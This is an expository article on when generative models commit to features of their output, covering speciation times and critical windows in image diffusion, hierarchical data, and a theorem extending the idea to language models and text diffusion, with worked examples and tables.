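A simple calculation shows why the choice happens at such high noise when the data have many dimensions. Suppose a model draws from two equally likely Gaussian clusters with variance 1 in every coordinate, and the centres differ by 1 in each of the $d$ coordinates. The blending process shrinks this difference to $e^{-t}$ and keeps the variance at 1. Handke and colleagues show that everything then depends on one number, the squared distance between the centres divided by the variance:

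$$\lambda(t)=\frac{d\,e^{-2t}}{1}=d\,e^{-2t}.$$

For a canvas from either cluster, the log-odds in favour of that cluster have mean $\lambda/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt\lambda$. The log-odds are close to zero when $\lambda$ is small, but as $\lambda$ grows, their mean comes to far exceed their standard deviation and the cluster becomes clear. The choice happens in between, around $\lambda=1$, which gives $t=\tfrac12\ln d$.

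For $d=3{,}072$ this is $t\approx4.0$, when less than 2% of the original signal is left. An observer who saw only one coordinate could guess the cluster correctly just 50.4% of the time. With all 3,072 coordinates, the observer could guess correctly 69% of the time, because the coordinates' signals add up faster than their noise.

The table shows the same example across the window. The last column gives the rates from a forward-reverse experiment with a perfect model. They are lower than the best-guess rates because the model draws a cluster at random according to the odds, while the best guess is always the likelier cluster.

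| Time $t$ | $\lambda$ | Correct guesses of the cluster | Completions that keep the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 56 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2.9 | 10 | 94% | 92% |
| 4.0 | 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 5.2 | 0.1 | 56% | 51% |

As $\lambda$ falls from 10 to 0.1, $t$ rises by $\tfrac12\ln100\approx2.3$, regardless of the dimension. Multiplying the number of coordinates by 100 would shift the whole window 2.3 units towards higher noise without narrowing it.

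As the number of dimensions grows, the window narrows relative to the time at which it occurs, and physicists call speciation a phase transition in this sense. The narrowing is slow, with the width falling from 57% of the central time for 3,072 dimensions to 31% for three million. The switch is instantaneous only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Li and Chen have proved bounds on critical windows that don't need this limit.

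### The same window on another clock

Many image models, including EDM2, use a different noising process. It keeps the picture at full strength and adds noise with an ever larger standard deviation $\sigma$. Researchers call this process *variance-exploding* and the blending process *variance-preserving*. For the same two clusters,

$$\lambda=\frac{d}{1+\sigma^2},$$

so the choice is centred near $\sigma=\sqrt d$, or about 55 for 3,072 coordinates. The value of $\lambda$ falls from 10 to 0.1 as $\sigma$ rises from 17.5 to 175. With a hundred times as many coordinates, the window would stretch from about 175 to 1,750. This is the time scale, mentioned earlier, on which the window does not get relatively narrower with dimension. Handke and colleagues could not say whether this difference between the two processes matters in practice.

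The difference comes entirely from how each process measures time. Dividing a variance-preserving canvas by $e^{-t}$ restores the picture to its original scale and leaves noise with variance $\sigma^2=e^{2t}-1$. The two processes therefore produce the same canvases at different scales, with $t=\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2)$. In both, $\sigma$ grows about tenfold across the window, so the window's width in $\ln\sigma$ is about $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

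*Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (Causin and Marta, 2026) and *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) both prove the equivalence for data of any shape. For someone using a model, the relevant measure of time is the number of sampling steps. The window takes up the same number of steps in any dimension if they are evenly spaced in $\ln\sigma$, but a number that grows with $\sqrt d$ if they are evenly spaced in $\sigma$.

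The time of the split also depends on how the split is defined. In the example with −1 and +1, the centre begins to repel the canvas at $t\approx0.44$ under the random sampler, but the density of noisy canvases doesn't develop two peaks until $t\approx0.35$, slightly later in generation. Causin and Marta's formulas show that the density splits at the same noise level under both samplers, whereas the time when the centre starts to repel the canvas depends on the sampler. Under a deterministic sampler, the centre in this example repels the canvas from the start, which fits the earlier observation that the initial noise then determines the cluster.

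### From clusters to photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so 3,072 colour values carry much less independent evidence than 3,072 independent coordinates. To allow for this, Biroli and colleagues replaced $d$ with $\Lambda$, the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. If that direction separates the classes, speciation should occur when noise blurs it:

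$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_S=\tfrac12\ln\Lambda.$$

They trained models on two classes at a time, such as pandas and seashores. As in the collapse experiment, they resumed each run twice from the same canvas, but this time they checked whether both results showed the same class. The table compares their predictions with the rule for independent coordinates. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the numbers after ImageNet are image widths in pixels.

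| Dataset | Values per picture, $d$ | $\tfrac12\ln d$ | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 3.47 | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.02 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
| ImageNet16 | 768 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet32 | 3,072 | 4.02 | 12.11 | 1.25 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 4.71 | 60.52 | 2.05 |

On every dataset, the share of pairs that agreed rose from 50% well before the predicted time to nearly 100% well after it. When Biroli and colleagues measured time in units of $t_S$, the curves for these very different pictures looked similar. So $\tfrac12\ln\Lambda$ is a useful estimate for real photographs, while $\tfrac12\ln d$ puts the choice far too early.

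The estimate is still rough. Biroli and colleagues note that the 1 on the right-hand side is a convention, and that another number of similar size would work equally well when $\Lambda$ is large. For ImageNet16, $\Lambda$ is only 3.05, so replacing the 1 with a 2 would lower the prediction from 0.56 to 0.21.

### Objects made of parts

Images, unlike the two clusters, have features at several levels. A cat has a face, the face has eyes, and the eyes have edges and colours. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart studied how this hierarchy affects the forward-reverse experiment. They compared original and completed ImageNet pictures using the activations of an image classifier. Activations in the last layers, which reflect the class, changed abruptly at a threshold noise level, while those in the early layers, which respond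 to simple local features, changed smoothly over the whole range of noise. Just beyond the threshold, a completed picture can therefore show a new kind of object that still contains details of the old one.

One explanation uses the *random hierarchy model*, a kind of artificial data that works like a simple grammar. The class is a symbol at the top of a tree. A randomly chosen rule replaces it with a short string of lower-level symbols, other rules replace each of those in turn, and the symbols on the bottom level form the data. Each symbol can have several replacements, just as a face can have different kinds of eyes, but no string can stand for two symbols. Belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree, can calculate the ideal denoiser exactly.

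A small example shows how the threshold arises. Suppose every level has ten symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of four pairs. Of the 100 possible pairs, 40 are then valid. Suppose also that the noise leaves a probability $p$ for the correct symbol at each position in a pair. The correct pair has probability $p^2$, and the rest is spread over 99 other pairs, of which three stand for the correct parent and 36 for wrong ones. On average, the probability of the correct parent is roughly

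$$p'=\frac{p^2+\tfrac{3}{99}(1-p^2)}{p^2+\tfrac{39}{99}(1-p^2)}.$$

If $p$ is exactly 0.5, so is $p'$. Each level is more certain than the one below it when $p$ is above 0.5, because the rules help to correct mistakes, and less certain when $p$ is below 0.5. After ten levels, a starting value of 0.6 rises to 0.89, while 0.4 falls to 0.11, barely better than chance. As noise increases, $p$ falls gradually at the bottom of the tree, but the class at the top is lost over a narrow range of noise.

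Unlike two-cluster theories, the hierarchical theory also predicts that changes will spread over larger and larger parts of the picture near the threshold, because replacing a high-level symbol changes everything below it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 344 starting pictures and 128 completions of each. The changes were correlated across the whole picture when the noise reached about 60–70% of the schedule, which is also where the class changed. Sclocchi and colleagues point out that neither Biroli and colleagues nor Li and Chen consider hierarchical data, so their theories don't predict this growth. The result supports a layered structure in natural images, though it doesn't show that they follow a strict tree like the artificial grammar.

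### Classes with the same average

The estimate $\tfrac12\ln\Lambda$ assumes that the classes have different average pictures, but two kinds of texture could have the same average and differ only in contrast. Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues (2026), whose theory Handke and colleagues summarise, removed this assumption. They split the log-odds between two classes into an average part, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a part that varies randomly from canvas to canvas. Speciation occurs when the two parts are similar in size. The theory still requires that an ideal observer could identify the class after a small amount of noise is added, so it doesn't apply to arbitrary labels.

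The Gaussian example shows how much this can change the timing. Suppose both clusters have their centre at zero, but the variance of each coordinate is 1 in one cluster and 2 in the other. Noise reduces the difference in variance to $e^{-2t}$. To a good approximation at high noise, the evidence then depends on

$$\lambda\approx\tfrac12\,d\,e^{-4t},$$

which reaches 1 at $t\approx1.8$ for 3,072 coordinates, compared with 4.0 for clusters with different centres. The window is also half as wide, at 1.15 units instead of 2.3. No single direction separates these clusters, so the largest variance $\Lambda$ can't predict when they split.

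### Most splits are lopsided

Raya and Ambrogioni's example is symmetrical, with −1 and +1 equally likely and equally far from the centre. As the noise falls, the single peak in the density of noisy canvases splits into two equal ones. Mathematicians call this split a *pitchfork*, after the shape of its diagram. Causin and Marta proved that a pitchfork requires exact mirror symmetry in the data. The typical event is instead a *fold*, in which the existing peak remains and a second peak appears some distance away, along with a low point between them.

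A thin ruler pressed from both ends behaves the same way. A perfectly straight ruler could buckle to either side, but a slightly bent one bends further in the same direction, and the opposite bend becomes possible only under greater pressure.

To see which event occurs in real data, Causin and Marta used pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They took 1,000 pictures of each class, reduced each to 30 numbers and calculated the exact score. For trousers and sneakers, a second peak appeared at $\sigma\approx4.5$, and the event was clearly a fold. When they added a mirror image of every data point, it became a pitchfork at $\sigma\approx4.9$.

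The fold shows that a canvas need not be balanced between two equal valleys, as it is popularly pictured, but there is still a critical window. The log-odds calculation doesn't require symmetry, because a difference in how common the classes are only adds a constant. The peak that appears first doesn't receive too many samples either, because a sampler with the exact score still produces the classes in the right proportions. Causin and Marta's analysis also holds the noise level fixed, so it shows when a second peak appears, which may not be when a canvas's class is settled during denoising.

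### Overlapping classes and imperfect networks

Speciation doesn't always follow the labels people use. Causin and Marta also tested pullovers and coats, which look much more alike than trousers and sneakers. The first split was almost at right angles to the direction between the average pullover and the average coat. Coats made up 60% of the probability at one peak and 40% at the other, so the split mainly separated types of garment that each included both pullovers and coats. A classifier trained on those labels could miss such a split.

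Some data, such as colours, have no separate classes. Causin and Marta consider points spread evenly around a circle, which could represent the hues on a colour wheel. At a definite noise level, the central peak turns into a ring, but all parts of the ring are equally likely. The hue then becomes clear gradually as the noise decreases. For a circle of radius $r$, noise with $\sigma=0.32r$ leaves an uncertainty of about 18 degrees, and noise with $\sigma=0.1r$ leaves about 6 degrees.

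Errors in the network can shift a split or remove it. At a fold, to a first approximation, the only part of the error that matters is the part that points from one emerging peak towards the other. Causin and Marta trained six small networks on the trousers and sneakers. In two, the score at the critical point was off by only 4–5%, but most of that error pointed in this direction, and no second peak appeared in the range of noise tested. The other four had errors of about 1% and did separate the classes, though not always at the right noise level. Sarkar calculates that errors near the boundary between two clusters can grow by a factor of about $e^{\mathrm{SNR}/2}$, or roughly 150 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.

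These results complicate the assumption of an exact score. The theory of speciation needs this assumption, but an exact score would make a real model copy its training pictures. A smoother score prevents collapse late in the run, but Biroli and colleagues warn that smoothing it early on could distort the choice of class. The model might then draw convincing pictures of every class but in the wrong proportions.

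## Can one theory cover both image and language models?

Most of the explanations so far rely on a score or a landscape with valleys. A model that writes text one token at a time has neither, since no slope leads from "cat" to "dog". Li and colleagues instead based their theory on two things that step-by-step generators share: a process that erases outputs, and the distances between groups of erased outputs. Their theorem, which has a short proof, covers both images and text.

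The theorem concerns commitment to a class, which is one of two meanings of "speciation" that *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes. The other, a change in the shape of the landscape, has no counterpart in text.

### What the theorem predicts

The theorem predicts how the forward-reverse experiment turns out for a group of outputs. Suppose we take many pictures of brown cats, partly erase them and let the full model complete them. After a little erasure, we get brown cats back. After more, we may get cats of every colour, in the proportions in which the model normally draws them. The theorem gives a range of erasure levels in which this second result must occur.

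Brown cats are the *initial* sub-population here. Cats of every colour are the *target* sub-population, which must contain the initial one. Three quantities matter once we have chosen a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

- $T_{\text{end}}$ is the smallest amount of erasure at which the erased initial group lies within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ from the erased target group.
- $T_{\text{start}}$ is the largest amount of erasure at which the erased target group still lies at a distance of at least $1-\epsilon^2$ from everything outside it.
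- $W$ is the share of the model's outputs outside the target divided by the share inside it. If a quarter of the model's pictures show cats, $W=3$.

Let $p^{\text{target}}$ be the model's normal distribution of cats, and let $p^{\text{init},t}$ be the distribution of the completed pictures after erasure by an amount $t$. Whenever $T_{\text{end}}\le t\le T_{\text{start}}$, the theorem guarantees that

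$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p^{\text{init},t},\,p^{\text{target}}\big)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

If cats make up at least half of the output, the factor in brackets is at most 1.71. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the distance is at most 0.017, so the best test could distinguish a completed picture from a fresh picture of a cat with at most 50.9% accuracy.

The range from $T_{\text{end}}$ to $T_{\text{start}}$ is a plateau, where the animal is settled and the colour is still open. Critical windows are the gaps between plateaus. The window in which a model goes from "any animal" to "cat" runs from the end of the animal plateau to the start of the cat plateau.

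Li and Chen simulated an example of this using single numbers in four clusters, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with variance 1. The table shows what happens to the cluster at −14,900 in a forward-reverse experiment with the blending process described earlier. The values are for equally common clusters and use the exact distances between them, with $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Amount of erasure $t$ | What the model returns |
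|---|---|
| 0 to 3.7 | The same cluster |
| 3.7 to 6.0 | Critical window |
| 6.0 to 8.7 | Either of the two negative clusters, about equally often |
| 8.7 to 11.0 | Critical window |
| Above 11.0 | Any of the four clusters, about equally often |

In the simulation, the completed points ended up in the clusters that Li and Chen's formulas predicted. The theorem applies to the first, third and last rows. It does not describe what happens inside a window, where the share of completed points that end up in the original cluster could fall gradually or all at once.

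### The proof

The first step uses the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Here the detour goes through a third set of pictures, made by taking cats of every colour, erasing them by the same amount, and letting the full model complete them. The distance from completed brown cats to fresh cats is therefore at most the distance from completed brown cats to this third set plus the distance from the third set to fresh cats.

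By the *data processing inequality*, passing two samples through the same random procedure can't make them easier to tell apart. The same model completes both groups and works only from the erased pictures, so the completed groups are at most as far apart as the erased ones. The erased groups are within $\epsilon$ of each other at $T_{\text{end}}$, and they stay that close at every larger $t$ because further erasure is another random procedure.

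To limit the distance between completed cats and fresh cats, imagine a second model that can draw only cats. If this model completed the erased cats, the results would have exactly the normal distribution of cats. The full model differs from it only because it gives some probability to the possibility that an erased picture came from something else. For an erased picture $y$, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

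$$P(\text{not a cat}\mid y)=\frac{W\,q(y)}{W\,q(y)+p(y)}\le\max(1,W)\,\frac{q(y)}{q(y)+p(y)},$$

where $p$ is the density of erased cats and $q$ the density of everything else after the same erasure. A standard inequality shows that the last fraction, averaged over erased cats, is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2}$. If the total variation distance is at least $1-\epsilon^2$, this is at most $\epsilon/\sqrt2$. The square root explains why the theorem demands a separation of $1-\epsilon^2$ when a closeness of $\epsilon$ is enough elsewhere.

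Adding the two limits gives the bound. The argument requires only that each stage of erasure depends on the stage before and that the model reverses the erasure correctly, so it doesn't rely on a score or a Gaussian distribution.

### What the earlier theorem required

Li and Chen had already proved a similar result for image diffusion in 2024. They used the same detour and the same argument for the two completed groups. But they compared the full model with the cats-only model by adding up the differences between their scores over the whole denoising process. This relies on Girsanov's theorem, which compares continuous random paths, so it doesn't apply directly to tokens.

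It also required assumptions about the data. Each cluster had to be *strongly log-concave*, which means that it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian. The scores had to be smooth and limited in size. Up to a constant factor, the resulting bound was

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\overline W}\,K^2\left(\overline R^2+M^2+\sqrt{M}\,\Psi^4+\sqrt{\overline M}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters, $\overline W$ is the largest ratio between their weights, and $\overline R$ is the largest distance from the origin to a cluster's mean. $\Psi$ measures how spread out the clusters are. $M$ is an upper bound on the average fourth power of a noisy picture's length, and $\overline M$ is a similar bound for the scores.

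These terms become very large in high dimensions. For pure Gaussian noise with 3,072 values, the average fourth power of the length is about 9.4 million, so $M^2$ is about $9\times10^{13}$. The bound therefore rules something out only if the tolerance $\epsilon$ is below roughly $10^{-14}$. Li and Chen pointed out that a class such as "cat" could consist of many small log-concave clusters around individual pictures, rather than a single one. But $K$ would then be very large, and the bound grows with $K^2$.

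The new theorem removes all of these terms. Li and Chen's separate and much sharper result for Gaussian clusters still had a small correction to the window's position, which grew as $\ln\ln d$, and the new theorem removes that too.

Li and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the theory makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data, but in the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that it makes "very few". One important assumption is that the model exactly reverses its erasing process. This is automatically true of a language model, because cutting a text back recovers an earlier state of the run. An image model's score is imperfect, so the pictures it completes may not follow its usual distribution, and the theorem then holds only approximately.

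In a summary for general readers, Li and colleagues say the theory covers "all generative models". But the paper excludes two kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and consistency models, because they can turn noise into a picture in a single run of the network, leaving no sequence of steps in which a window could occur.

### Two clusters and two strings

For two Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the theory agrees with the speciation time of $\tfrac12\ln d$ that Biroli and colleagues found. Li and colleagues centre the window on the logarithm of the distance between the clusters. When the clusters differ equally in every coordinate, that distance grows as $\sqrt d$, so its logarithm is $\tfrac12\ln d$ plus a constant.

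In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, their formulas put the window between $t\approx2.0$ and $t\approx6.3$ for $\epsilon=0.1$. The exact distances put it between 2.4 and 4.7. Both ranges contain the physicists' value of 4.0. The formulas give a wider range than the exact distances, but they hold in any number of dimensions.

Masked text gives an even simpler case. Suppose a model can write only two strings, with equal probability, and the strings differ in $h$ places. The erasing process masks each symbol with probability $t$. If even one of the $h$ differing symbols is still visible, it identifies the string. If all of them are masked, the erased strings look the same. The probability that all are masked is $t^h$, so the total variation distance between the erased strings is

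$$\mathrm{TV}=1-t^h.$$

The strings are therefore well separated as long as $t^h\le\epsilon^2$, and nearly indistinguishable once $t^h\ge1-\epsilon$. This puts the window between

$$T_{\text{after}}=\epsilon^{2/h}\quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{before}}=(1-\epsilon)^{1/h}.$$

The table gives the results for $\epsilon=0.1$. Its last two columns show the average number of differing symbols visible at each end.

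| Differing places $h$ | $T_{\text{after}}$ | $T_{\text{before}}$ | Width | Visible at $T_{\text{before}}$ | Visible at $T_{\text{after}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.044 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.0045 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The window is about ten times narrower when there are ten times as many differences. In both cases, it runs from an average of about 0.1 visible differences to about 4.5. When the strings differ in 1,000 places, the model reaches these averages after revealing a much smaller share of the text. The number of places where the strings agree does not affect the window.

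In any single run, the choice between the two strings happens the instant the first differing symbol appears. Until then both strings are equally likely, and afterwards only one is possible. The window has a width only because this symbol appears earlier in some runs than in others. A forward-reverse experiment would average over these runs, recovering the original string 99.5% of the time at $t=0.955$ and 55% at $t=0.999$.

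### Solving a problem as a random walk

A third example has a much wider window. Li and colleagues treat the solution of a maths problem as a walk along a number line, where each step of reasoning moves the walker up or down by one. The answer is right if the walker reaches $+A$ and wrong if it reaches $-A$. The feature is the model's mode, which can be strong or weak, and the two are equally common. Each step goes up with probability $0.5+\Delta$ in the strong mode and $0.5-\Delta$ in the weak mode.

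Erasing removes the most recent steps, so the distance between the modes depends on how many steps are left. With only a few steps, chance hides the difference. With many, the share of upward steps gives the mode away. Li and colleagues show that the modes are at least $1-\epsilon^2$ apart once the number of remaining steps reaches

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\epsilon^2)}{2\Delta^2}.$$

This formula does not depend on the length of the full text. If the strong mode goes up 60% of the time and the weak mode 40%, then $\Delta=0.1$, and the formula gives 265 steps for $\epsilon=0.1$. A direct calculation shows that about 160 are enough. After two steps, the strong mode is still within 0.1 of the mixture of both modes, so the window runs from about step 2 to about step 160, whether the solution has 1,000 steps or 10,000. Halving $\Delta$ would make the window about four times as long.

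So a critical window can be gradual. No single step settles the mode here, because each adds only a little evidence. The window looks narrow only in a much longer solution, which the example assumes. Li and colleagues require $A$ to be larger than the $n$ in their formula, which is 265 here. At an average gain of 0.2 per step, the strong mode would need more than 1,300 steps to reach 265. In a 100-step solution, the same two modes would never fully separate, and the window would extend beyond the end of the text.

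### Successive windows form a tree

A single output can pass through several windows, each narrowing the possibilities further. In the example with four clusters, the first window determines whether the output falls in the negative or the positive pair, and the second determines which cluster in that pair it belongs to. Li and colleagues describe such a sequence as a tree. The root contains all possible outputs, each branch leads to a smaller group, and the leaves are the sub-populations.

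Each group in the tree has its own amount of erasure, which must satisfy three conditions. At that amount, any two sub-populations whose branches first meet in the group must lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, and the whole group must lie at least $1-\epsilon^2$ away from everything outside it. The amount must also be larger for wider groups than for the groups they contain. If all three conditions hold, applying the theorem once at each level gives a series of plateaus. As the erasure increases, the completed outputs spread from one leaf to its immediate group, then to the next wider group, and eventually to everything the model can produce.

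Physicists have described diffusion models in a similar way, using a different approach. *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure* (Achilli et al., 2026) considers an image model with four categories. During denoising, the best guess about the final category can change back and forth, but in some periods it changes only among some of the categories. These periods correspond to the plateaus in the tree.

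The shape of the tree depends on the erasing process as well as on the data. Suppose a model writes "brown cat", "brown dog", "black cat" or "black dog". If we erase from the right, the animal disappears first, so the group above "brown cat" contains both brown animals. If we erase from the left, the colour disappears first, so the group above "brown cat" contains both cats. Li and colleagues prove that any order of erasing produces its own tree.

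A model's tree will therefore match the process that produced its training data only if both work in the same order. For example, an author may choose the culprit of a detective story before writing the first line, while an autoregressive model trained on that story generates the opening first. When the erasing process is the same, small errors in what the model has learned leave the tree unchanged but increase its tolerance. If each of the model's sub-populations lies within $\delta/2$ of the true one, the tolerance becomes $\epsilon+\sqrt\delta$, so even an error of 0.005 in each sub-population adds 0.1.

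Li and colleagues also speculate that autoregressive models could learn more complex hierarchies than diffusion models, because their trees can be much deeper. Each new token can add a branch, so the number of levels can grow in proportion to the text's length. In diffusion models, Gaussian noise shrinks all distances in the data by the same factor, which allows fewer separate windows.

For clusters with $\epsilon=0.1$, two successive windows stay separate only if the distance between the wider groups is at least about ten times the distance within them. In the four-cluster example, that ratio is 150. Ten separate splits would need distances that range over a factor of about a billion. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 whole-number values from 0 to 255, so the greatest possible distance between two different pictures is about 14,000 times the smallest. That range would fit about five separate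 splits if every split worked like one between two such clusters.

Depth alone is weak evidence of complexity, though. Li and colleagues' example of a deep tree uses strings in which every combination of symbols is possible. A record of 100 independent coin tosses would have a tree with 100 levels, because each toss adds a branch, but a model could learn nothing from it except that the coin is fair. A diffusion model may also fix many unrelated features in the same window, which would make its tree shallow without making its pictures simple. Li and colleagues don't test whether deeper trees help a model learn.

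### Even spacing, unknown distances and rare features

The theorem is only useful if $T_{\text{end}}$ is smaller than $T_{\text{start}}$, and this isn't guaranteed. Suppose that yellow, orange and red cars form three evenly spaced clusters. No amount of noise will make orange and red interchangeable while keeping yellow distinct, because yellow is as close to orange as red is and blends with it just as early. $T_{\text{end}}$ is then larger than $T_{\text{start}}$, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to any amount of erasure.

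Li and Chen describe features that avoid this problem. Outputs that share such a feature must be closer to one another than to outputs that lack it, as the two negative clusters are. Features that vary continuously, such as colour, height and orientation, don't form such groups, so they may have no plateau.

Even when a plateau exists, the theorem doesn't locate it. Someone has to choose the sub-populations and work out how distinguishable they are after each amount of erasure. This takes a few lines of algebra for two Gaussian clusters or two strings, but for photographs of cats it is harder than running the forward-reverse experiment. The theorem explains why a plateau should appear if the groups separate in the right way, but it can't predict the noise level at which Stable Diffusion fixes the colour of a car.

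The methods described earlier can do more here because they use more information. Biroli and colleagues estimate the position of the shift from the variance of the data, and Handke and colleagues estimate the uncertainty about the class from the trained model. Both methods apply only to diffusion. In text, a researcher can sometimes read the position directly from the point where two kinds of answer first differ, as Li and colleagues do for a fill-in-the-blank task.

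Rare features weaken the bound because they make $W$ large. If the target makes up 1% of a model's outputs, $W=99$, and with $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is

$$0.01\left(1+\frac{99}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.71.$$

A distance of 0.71 is so large that the completed outputs could differ from the target most of the time.

Much of this weakness comes from the last inequality in the proof, which is unnecessarily loose. The average of $q/(q+p)$ over erased outputs from the target is the total of $pq/(p+q)$, and $pq/(p+q)$ is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$. The average is therefore at most $1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, which is at most $\epsilon^2$. This tightens the bound to $\epsilon+\max(1,W)\,\epsilon^2$, or about 0.02 in the same example.

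Rarity still has a real effect that a better proof could not remove. Suppose a model writes 10,000 stories, of which 100 are about ferrets. Every ferret story opens with "Something squeaked", and so do 99 of the other 9,900. The openings of ferret stories and other stories are then 0.99 apart in total variation distance, close to the maximum of 1, but only 100 of the 199 stories that open with "Something squeaked" are about ferrets. If we cut a ferret story back to those two words and let the model continue, about half of the continuations will not be about ferrets.

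The same cut hardly affects the other stories. Only 1% of them open with those words, and about half of these would turn into ferret stories, so 99.5% would still be about something else. The same amount of erasure can therefore remove a rare feature and leave common ones almost unchanged. A feature that occurs once in a hundred outputs is kept only if its overlap with everything else is much smaller than one in a hundred.

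## Do text diffusion models decide more abruptly than image models?

Masked text diffusion can fix a feature of its output far more abruptly than image diffusion, at least in a mathematical example that Chen and Wang constructed in 2026. With other ways of corrupting text, features become fixed over wider windows of the generation process, much like those in images. Experiments on trained text models have mostly measured how early an observer can predict the answer, which doesn't show how abruptly the answer became fixed.

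### Three ways to corrupt a text

LLaDA replaces tokens with a mask symbol. *Uniform diffusion* replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. By time $t$, each token remains unchanged with probability $e^{-t}$ and is otherwise replaced with a random one. Nothing in the corrupted text marks which tokens are wrong. *Gaussian diffusion* turns each token into a list of numbers, adds noise as an image model does, and converts the numbers back into tokens at the end.

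In all three, one run of the network, or *model call*, estimates the probabilities of the possible tokens at every position. A diffusion model can therefore fill many positions per call, while an ordinary language model needs one call per token. But the sampler draws the tokens from each call independently, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both possible, it may write "New Angeles".

### A window of twenty symbols

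Chen and Wang randomly picked an exponentially large set of strings of $d$ binary symbols, called codewords, and asked how a model could produce each codeword equally often. Suppose there are 1,000 symbols and $2^{300}$ codewords. In masked diffusion, each newly revealed symbol roughly halves the number of codewords that match the visible symbols. With 290 symbols visible, about 1,000 codewords match, and the hidden symbols are close to coin tosses. With 310 visible, the chance that a second codeword matches is about one in 1,000. The codeword is settled over a span of about 20 symbols, and this span stays the same for longer strings.

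In uniform diffusion, an ideal observer can identify the codeword as long as fewer than about 190 symbols are wrong. But the number of wrong symbols at a given noise level varies by chance, typically by about 12 in either direction. Near the threshold, the codeword can be recovered in some runs but not others, which widens the window. The table shows how much the corruption must increase for the chance of recovering the codeword to fall from 99.9% to 0.1% when there are $2^{0.3d}$ codewords.

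| Length $d$ | Masked: visible symbols | Share of length | Uniform: average wrong symbols | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 to 290 | 2% | 155 to 233 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30,010 to 29,990 | 0.02% | 18,550 to 19,320 | 0.8% |

Chen and Wang also let the tolerated error shrink as the strings get longer, which adds a logarithm. The informative noise levels then make up a fraction of the range of order $\log(d)/d$ for masked diffusion and $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}$ for uniform and Gaussian diffusion.

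The window is narrower only if masking noise is measured by the number of visible symbols, which samplers control directly. A forward-reverse experiment that masks each of 1,000 symbols with probability 0.7 would leave about 300 visible, but that number would vary by about 14 from trial to trial, so the average over many trials would show a window that also narrows only as $1/\sqrt d$.

### Why a narrow window takes longer to find

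The sampler in this example has the information that the codewords are random but not how many there are, so it can't determine where the window lies. The network is also allowed small errors. Well before the window, the hidden symbols are so close to coin tosses that a network could predict "50–50" everywhere and stay within the permitted error. Well after it, a partial string the sampler has generated almost certainly matches no codeword. Such strings never occur in training, so the network may output anything for them, including "50–50".

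The sampler is sure to get useful information only from calls close to the window, so it has to try more noise levels when the window is narrower. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about $d$ calls for masked diffusion and about $\sqrt d$ for the other two. For nearly all sets of codewords, any masked sampler that makes far fewer than $d$ calls produces a distribution at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one.

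For uniform and Gaussian diffusion, Chen and Wang give a method that needs only about $\sqrt d$ network calls. To find the window, it feeds random strings to the network at different noise levels and checks how closely each reconstruction resembles its input. At noise levels below the window, the resemblance is weaker than it would be if all strings were possible. The method then crosses the window in small denoising steps and recovers the codeword with one last call.

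Critics of masked models usually argue that the models can't revise a token once they have written it, so a mistake made while filling several positions at once is permanent. The ability to revise would not remove the obstacle Chen and Wang identify, because their lower bound covers every algorithm that relies on the masked network's outputs, including algorithms that erase tokens and draw them again.

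Nearly all of the model calls are spent searching for the window. In the example with 1,000 symbols, a masked sampler given the window's location could fill 290 positions at random, the next 20 with one call each, and the rest with a final call. It could reuse that location for every later string. The separation therefore matters most when a sampler is applied to an unfamiliar distribution, and less once the windows have been located.

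The lower bound also concerns a constructed family of distributions and errors chosen adversarially to hide the window. The predictions of a network with no errors would immediately reveal the number of codewords through tiny departures from 50–50. Natural text is very different from a random set of strings, because its words help predict one another. Chen and Wang warn against concluding from the result that one kind of diffusion is better, since masked models have other advantages, such as filling in a text in any order.

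Earlier work showed that masked diffusion needs few calls when a text's *dual total correlation* is low. This is the uncertainty about the whole text minus the sum of the uncertainties that remain about each token once all the others are known. It is 1 bit for the earlier example of two strings that differ in many places, however long they are. Chen and Wang's other main result is a similar guarantee for uniform and Gaussian diffusion. The guarantee is much less useful for the $2^{300}$ codewords, whose dual total correlation is about 300 bits.

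### Broad classes behave as they do in images

Choosing one codeword among $2^{300}$ is an extreme case. For a choice between two broad classes, *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* finds nearly the same rule as for images. Its theory covers binary data corrupted by random flips, which is uniform diffusion with a vocabulary of two symbols. Let $\Theta$ be the correlation that remains between a symbol and its original value, and $\Lambda$ the largest variance of the data, as before. Speciation then occurs when

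$$\Theta^2\Lambda=1.$$

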